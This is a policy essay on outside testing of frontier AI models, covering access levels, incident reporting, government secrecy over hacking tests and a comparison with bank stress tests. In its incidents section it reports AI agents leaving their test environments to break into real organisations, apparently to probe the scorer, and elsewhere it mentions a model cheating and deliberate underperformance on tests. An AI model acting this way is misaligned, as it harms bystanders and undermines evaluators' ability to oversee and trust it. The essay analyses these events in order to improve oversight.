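| AL2 ("grey-box") | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible outputs | Substantial | How strong an ability is or how likely a behaviour is, more precisely |
| AL3 ("white-box") | All internal data, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Whether an ability is missing or only hidden, with the most confidence |

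AL1 is better for showing that a danger exists than for ruling one out, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a different prompt.

The probabilities available at AL2 make measurements more precise. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a question 30% of the time. If an evaluator asks the question ten times, their estimate is typically off by about 14 percentage points, but an evaluator who can see the model's probability for that answer can read the 30% directly.

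The advantage of seeing probabilities is greater for rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A product that receives a million such requests would give that answer about 100 times. But evaluators can use probabilities to find only the outputs they think to look for. Probabilities also help less when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning.

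At AL3, an evaluator can train the model further on a task it failed. If the model performs well after a little training, it probably already had the ability and the earlier score understated it. If extensive training makes no difference, the evaluator has much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

These labels don't show whether the model's safeguards were on. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with only black-box access can still use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators should therefore report both their level of access and the version they tested.

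Time can limit an evaluation as much as access does. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would have been long enough for the automated tests in AISI's 2024 pilot scheme, but not for the more detailed work that might follow. Tests of agents need even more time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took 42.6 hours, so testers who wanted to fix faults between runs could finish only three runs of that length in a week.

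Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when abilities change dramatically or the release decision depends on the results. They hope to clarify the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. But choosing a level this way requires a rough idea of how capable the model is before outsiders have tested it. If the developer has underestimated its model, outsiders may get too little access to discover the mistake. It would be safer to start at AL2 for every new model and keep AL1 for updates that score about the same as their predecessors on a fixed set of tests.

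### When tests reached real systems

Some of the most useful information of 2026 came from tests that went wrong. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Until then, OpenAI had not connected its records of the agents' work with Hugging Face's evidence of a break-in.

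METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published accounts alongside OpenAI's. METR investigated the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and concluded that the agents had seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. A record of the break-in alone would not have shown this. With this finding, other evaluators also know to check whether their own scoring gives agents a reason to leave the test.

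Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April. It suspended external cyber evaluations and later resumed them. The suspension protected bystanders, but while it lasted, outsiders could learn less about what the company's models could do. Evaluators who can quickly show that their test environments are secure will lose less time to such suspensions.

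AISI had its own incident when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack during a cyber test. AISI then tested for the same kind of attack in simulation and reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried it out more often than earlier OpenAI models. An evaluator that works with several companies can use an incident with one company's model to decide what to test in another's. On 1 October AISI described changes to the security of its tests and the remaining work, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

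Until a government knows that an AI agent has broken into its systems, it can't fix the security gap, preserve its logs or find out whose information the agent could see. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on the government's Medicare portal, and OpenAI told the government only after a delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

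### Reporting incidents

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the American cyber-defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies call AI "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) gives the main definitions. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or controls its operator has imposed. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

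According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to report to both CAISSI and the NSA, and to share details with the public as early as feasible where appropriate. Near-misses are worth reporting because they can reveal the same weakness as an incident before anyone is hurt.

A duty to notify victims should not depend on whether the agencies class an event as a control incident. If an agent reaches a stranger's server because a tester misconfigured the network, that can be a control incident even though a person made the first mistake. If the agent was instead following instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its action as instructed, and so not primarily a control incident. This distinction makes sense for studying what agents do without direction, but the server's owner needs a warning in both cases.

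The definition is harder to apply in cyber evaluations, because testers instruct the agent to attack something. The practices recommend defining the intended limits of each agent's actions. If evaluators write these limits down before a run, they will leave less room for argument later about whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

A report to American agencies does not by itself warn a victim in another country. Britain is planning its own rules. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cyber security bill that would cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The bill would require reports of serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains. If the government set a similar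 deadline for AI developers, it should run from the moment a developer has good reason to suspect its agents. Proof could take days, and a developer could delay it by investigating slowly.

Also on 12 October, AISI published its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially since dangers now appear during development. It plans to work with developers, CAISSI and others on new technical practices and controls. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not want to make them mandatory itself. These priorities require companies to share different information. Evaluators can't find out by testing the finished model that an earlier version escaped its environment during training, so the developer has to tell them.

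### What companies tell each other

Developers also need to warn one another, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks could help recipients judge how urgent each warning is.

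Competition law limits how far this cooperation can go. Companies can usually warn rivals about an attack without revealing prices or release dates. An agreement to delay their models is riskier, since authorities may treat it as collusion even if the motive is safety. Governments that want developers to be able to pause together may have to permit it explicitly, under narrowly defined conditions. A government agency could collect each company's incident reports, remove the commercial details and pass on what the others need to know.

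### What governments tell each other

Governments share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also wrote the technical guidance on keeping records. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members agreed after meeting in San Diego in 2025:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design or run a test.
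- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and describe each evaluation separately.
- They should choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test to match.
- They should check their results, for example by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain they are.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
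- They should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work better in some than in others.

Two institutes could follow all these principles and still disagree about a model, because the principles don't specify how much effort to spend on elicitation or how much uncertainty is acceptable. But they could resolve the disagreement more easily, since each would know what the other had done.

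The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, how to test a whole AI system instead of only its model, or how flexible report templates should be. They also did not agree on what evaluators should do first when money is short, or which information they should share.

Three national institutes have since proposed answers, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems. France's recommends asking who will use a result and which results would change the next step, then starting with light tests and doing deeper ones only if the light tests find something. This is good advice, since an evaluation that couldn't change anyone's decision is a poor use of scarce time with a model. Canada's institute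 argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material such as dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The Network plans to work on further guidance next, particularly on agents.

Smaller groups of countries can share more sensitive material. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that includes exchanging information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026), the two countries will also explore exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. AISI and CAISI had already tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3 together in July and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, they did not have to rely on its developer for access.

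### Which government tests first?

The United States and Britain agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them. But in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior American official said the request was meant to make sure the government's own systems were secure before American partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

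Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners on 1 September without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* noted that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

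Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. British ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan said he and his colleagues had spent weeks in talks with the American government and the developers to keep AISI's access. He was confident it would continue, but added that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

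The American concern is reasonable, because a model that can find weaknesses in government networks is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional organisation that receives it could leak it. But testing in sequence could leave AISI with little or no time before release. Suppose American agencies use the full 30 days that the June order allows, and the developer releases the model the next day. If AISI has to wait for the review to finish, it gets the model only a day before customers do. If the agencies reported any urgent security problem within the first ten days, AISI could have the remaining 20 for its own tests.

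Having AISI wait also removes a check on the American tests. A second team with different tasks and harnesses may notice a fault the first one missed. AISI also has far more money for this work than CAISI does, although other American agencies contribute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support private testing companies and do more research on neglected problems, such as tracing the actions of AI agents. That would keep the institute useful if it lost access again, but it would not replace pre-release testing, which lets a developer fix a closed model before customers use it. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would make them partly dependent on the same access.

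### Secrets, security and dependence

Developers have good reasons to limit what they share. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and parts of its design. Someone who learns how a safeguard works could leak its weaknesses, and an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

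Other industries handle similar risks in ways that AI developers could copy. Auditors use temporary accounts, see only the documents they need, or read sensitive papers in a supervised room. A developer can also let evaluators examine a model's internal data through a controlled interface without giving them the model's weights. These measures take staff time, and some of the technology is awkward. For example, secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for confidential data, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage the risks, and that the benefits of wider access may outweigh them.

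Confidentiality agreements can protect legitimate secrets, but they can also keep an embarrassing result from the public. An agreement should therefore let the developer remove design details and instructions for misuse from a report, but not the evaluator's conclusion or the description of any limits on the evaluator's access.

Making evaluators independent of the companies they assess is harder. Even METR, which takes no payment, gets free access from companies and uses it for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model cheated at a high rate, which suggests that this access has not stopped METR from publishing unflattering results. Still, any evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next project has a reason to soften its criticism in the current one.

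The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September lets each company choose its own outside auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this because the auditors don't need a government licence, which avoids some common problems of licensing. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But a company can choose a lenient auditor, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient.

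Accreditation would be a middle course. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for testing firms that do certain government work, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. Companies elsewhere could still choose their auditors, but only from a list of competent ones. Accreditation doesn't protect an auditor from losing a client after a harsh report, so contracts should also run for several years and bar the developer from ending them over a finding.

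AISI depends on developers for models, though not for money, so a company that disliked AISI's conclusions could stop providing its models. A long-term agreement covering every frontier model a company makes would offer some protection, because the company would have to break the agreement openly to withhold one.

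## Should official tests and criteria be secret?

The US government has classified how it tests frontier models for hacking ability. Some secrecy is sensible, since nobody should publish working attacks or the answers to tests still in use. But it has also withheld the rules for using the results, and that secrecy needs a separate justification.

### What the executive order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

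The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, possibly well before ordinary customers do. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

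The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials. The wording is somewhat unclear about what the director decides. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes the director as deciding which models are covered, and other readers assume the director decides both.

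Agencies must "develop and maintain" the process, which Cooley takes to mean that they will update it as models improve. But the order sets no public schedule or procedure for revisions and doesn't require agencies to announce or explain them. The agencies will probably need to revise the process soon, because AISI has estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would be almost sixfold growth in a year. Officials could replace every task and move the threshold in that time without the public knowing.

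### What the government has withheld

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. However, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the government had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits.

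CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and found the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. The first response was 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group then narrowed its request, and on 30 October the government refused that too. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on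 Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the government's index lists:

| Withheld records | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber-information law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cyber-information law, confidential business information |

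The government said it could not separate out and release any part of these 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing by early November.

Even the index shows that officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The messages naming trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework.

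### The testing centre goes quiet

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had also told the government's civilian testing centre, then called CAISI, to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and working closely together.

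The halt outlasted the order's 60 days. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. It had also lost two directors. The White House had asked the first to resign within days of his appointment in April, and some officials linked this to the government's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director.

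The centre's staff now reportedly answer informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, and instead pointed to its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned. Some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That could be true, since independence had not given it much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the centre's tests seemed to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

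But a centre that reports to the White House and publishes nothing is in a weak position to contradict it. If officials softened one of the centre's findings, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

On 3 December, the White House met the six companies that had signed its voluntary accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither deadline applies to the government's tests.

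### Reasons for secrecy

Published test tasks can end up in a model's training data. This contamination may explain part of the drop in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 when METR left out its public tasks. A developer could also train a model to fail the published tasks while leaving its other hacking skills intact. That would be worse, because the test would make a dangerous model look safe.

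Some tasks are also dangerous in themselves. A good test of hacking may contain a working attack, or a flaw the software's maker hasn't fixed. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

Developers can learn about a secret threshold because the order lets them ask whether their models are covered. This weakens the argument for secrecy, which is that a developer who knows the pass mark can aim just below it. Suppose the government scores models from 0 to 100, and a developer can predict its own models' scores. If it always submits a model near the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie, each answer halves that range. After seven answers, the developer would know the threshold to within one point.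 Real developers submit few models and can't predict government scores so well, but a company that takes part often will still learn much more than a company that never does, or than people who have no model to adjust.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a different defence of secrecy. Nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework mostly gives the government a head start on new abilities, including ones useful for its own cyber operations. A government would keep what it learned private anyway. This account of the framework's purpose is plausible, but it weakens any claim that the framework reassures the public, because an agency that might want to use a model's hacking skills has interests beyond preventing their misuse.

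### Reasons against it

The most practical objection to secrecy is that errors last longer when fewer people can look for them. AISI disclosed that a router in its Zero Energy range was misconfigured, so readers could work out which conclusions still held. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified range, only people with clearance could notice it, and they might have little reason to announce it.

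Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its errors. Anyone could inspect SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, yet many stayed broken until OpenAI audited them. Before that audit, Artificial Analysis had dropped the test because models were copying answers. The errors in FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private, also remained until Epoch AI reviewed the problems. Secrecy protected them from contamination, but it meant that only the few people with access could check them.

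Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to prepare. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large firms have read the American rules, and the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Allen describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public, so it may not apply to open-source developers, but they can't confirm this without seeing the text. A small company that might be covered doesn't know whether to plan for a month's delay or how it could shorten one.

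Political pressure is the hardest problem to detect. Suppose two companies' models do equally well on the classified tasks, but the NSA designates only one as covered. The director may have had a good reason, such as that model solving the more dangerous tasks, or he may have been favouring a company on good terms with the president. Outsiders could at least see that the decision needed explaining if the scores and the threshold were public. Secrecy also prevents an honest director from clearing himself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly argues that both approvals and refusals can look like cronyism when nobody can see the reasons.

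Few critics want everything published. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations had asked the White House to release the framework, and quoted their request for "the parameters of the process". The parameters of a test can be public while its tasks stay secret. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and the R Street Institute, which favours free markets.

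### Deciding item by item

A government can make a separate decision about each part of a review:

| Item | Harm from publishing it | Harm from hiding it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Contamination, gaming, usable attacks | Faulty tasks survive | Secret while in use; release harmless ones afterwards |
| Scoring method | Some help with gaming | Nobody can tell what a score means | Public |
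| Threshold | Developers may aim just below it | Decisions can be inconsistent or political | Public in words; the exact score may stay secret |
| Result | May draw attackers to an unrepaired weakness | Customers and other reviewers learn nothing | Public after a short delay for repairs |
| Reasons for a revision | Very little | A weakening looks like a correction | Public at once |

The threshold is the most difficult of these. A government could publish a description, such as "can take over a well-defended company network without human help", and keep secret the score that counts as meeting it. Companies would then know what to test for, but not exactly how low their model would have to score to avoid designation.

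Officials could also change a secret passing score after seeing a model's result. To be able to prove later that they didn't, they can publish a digital fingerprint of the document containing the score before testing starts. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document, and any change to the document changes the code. When officials later release the document, or show it to a court, anyone who sees it can check that it is the original. The document must also include a long random string, because otherwise someone could calculate the fingerprint of every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

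A published result should also come with some explanation of the method. At the December meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Readers can't tell from that sentence alone what officials tested or how widespread a threat would have to be to worry them.

The reasons for a revision should be the easiest part to publish. The NSA could announce that it had replaced 40 of 100 tasks because the newest models solved nearly all of them, that it had rerun three older models on the new set, and that it had not moved the threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from this. The government has refused to release even part of a page, so outsiders cannot know whether the framework provides for such announcements.

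### Hidden tasks and public methods

Evaluators can publish some tasks and hide the rest. If they choose which tasks to publish at random, outsiders can use the public ones to estimate the quality of the hidden ones. For example, if evaluators publish a random half of 200 tasks and outsiders find 30 broken ones, the hidden half probably contains about as many.

The division also helps reveal contamination. If a new model solves 80 of the public tasks and 60 of the hidden ones, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 32. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, so the model has probably benefited from seeing the public tasks. Evaluators should therefore rely on the hidden score.

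This method uses up half the tasks, which is a big loss if each one took weeks to build. It also works less well for the most dangerous subjects. If evaluators can publish only harmless tasks, the public half is no longer a random sample, and the hidden tasks could have faults that the public ones don't.

Developers can disclose a lot about their tests of biological capabilities without publishing the full set of questions. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows it explains how each test relates to a threat, how it built and scored the test, which version of the model it used and how hard it tried to draw out the model's best performance. It also reports the results with their uncertainty,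 compares them with human performance where it can, and explains how they led to its conclusion about risk.

STREAM sets a reporting standard for developers, but a government could use it to report a classified hacking test. The standard would help readers see what was missing from the report. But the organisation that ran the test would also have written the report, so someone else would have to see the tasks to check that it was true.

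### Assessors with clearance

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already do AI and security research for the Defense Department in secure facilities. The proposal's main criticism is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake.

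Under the proposal, NIST would also consult the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA, and then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what a partner does. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and why a competitor had received it. The government could publish these criteria without releasing any test tasks.

The research centres don't rely on money from AI developers, so they are more independent of those companies than an auditor the companies hire. They are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays several of them for other work. They might be good at finding a broken task but poor at resisting a senior official who wanted a particular answer.

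Congress could reduce this weakness by having the assessors report to it as well as to the NSA. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. An annual summary could give the number of models tested and designated, the faults assessors found, and any decisions in which the director overruled them. The number of overruled decisions would be especially useful because it could reveal pressure without revealing any tasks.

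The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost. Assessors could avoid some of the delay by examining the tasks, scoring and threshold before any model arrives, so that they need less of the 30 days for each model.

### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has argued for years about how much of its annual stress test to reveal. In the test, it uses its own statistical models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. Banks generally regard holding more capital as costly, so they want a low estimate, much as an AI developer wants a low score for dangerous abilities.

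The Federal Reserve published the recession scenario, each bank's results and the capital requirement that followed, but not the full details of its models. In 2019 it began to publish more about the models, including estimated loss rates for groups of similar loans, but it still withheld some details. It was mainly concerned that banks would adjust their holdings to suit the models without becoming safer.

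For example, suppose two kinds of loan are equally risky, but the models wrongly predict losses of 6% on one and 4% on the other. A bank with $100 billion of the first kind could exchange them for the second and cut its predicted losses from $6 billion to $4 billion without changing its real risk. If every bank did this, they would hold the same kind of loan and could all get into trouble at once. Banks might also copy the official models instead of developing their own, and so miss the same dangers.

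Banks complained that they could neither predict nor challenge the capital requirements produced by secret models, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full and to invite public comment on the scenarios and on important changes to the models before using them. It argued that this would make the test more accountable and that outside comments could improve the models.

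Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had previously led bank supervision, voted against the proposal. He warned that banks would game a test they could see in full, and that consulting on changes would make the test slower to adapt to new risks. Both sides had a point, because if the models were public, banks could exploit an error in how they treat loans, but outsiders could also report it.

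The comparison supports keeping live hacking tasks secret, because a developer could train directly on them, probably more easily than a bank could rearrange its loans. But it does not support the American framework as it stands. Even before 2019, the Federal Reserve told the public what danger it was testing for, how each bank did and what the consequences were. The executive order names the danger, but the White House has not published the results of its reviews or their consequences.

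Barr's worry about delay applies more strongly to AI. A bank test can run on a yearly cycle, while a hacking test may be useful for only a few months. If a test stays useful for three and a half months, a two-month consultation before each change would take up more than half of that time. The NSA could instead put a revision into effect immediately, publish its reasons the same day, and take comments while the new test is in use.
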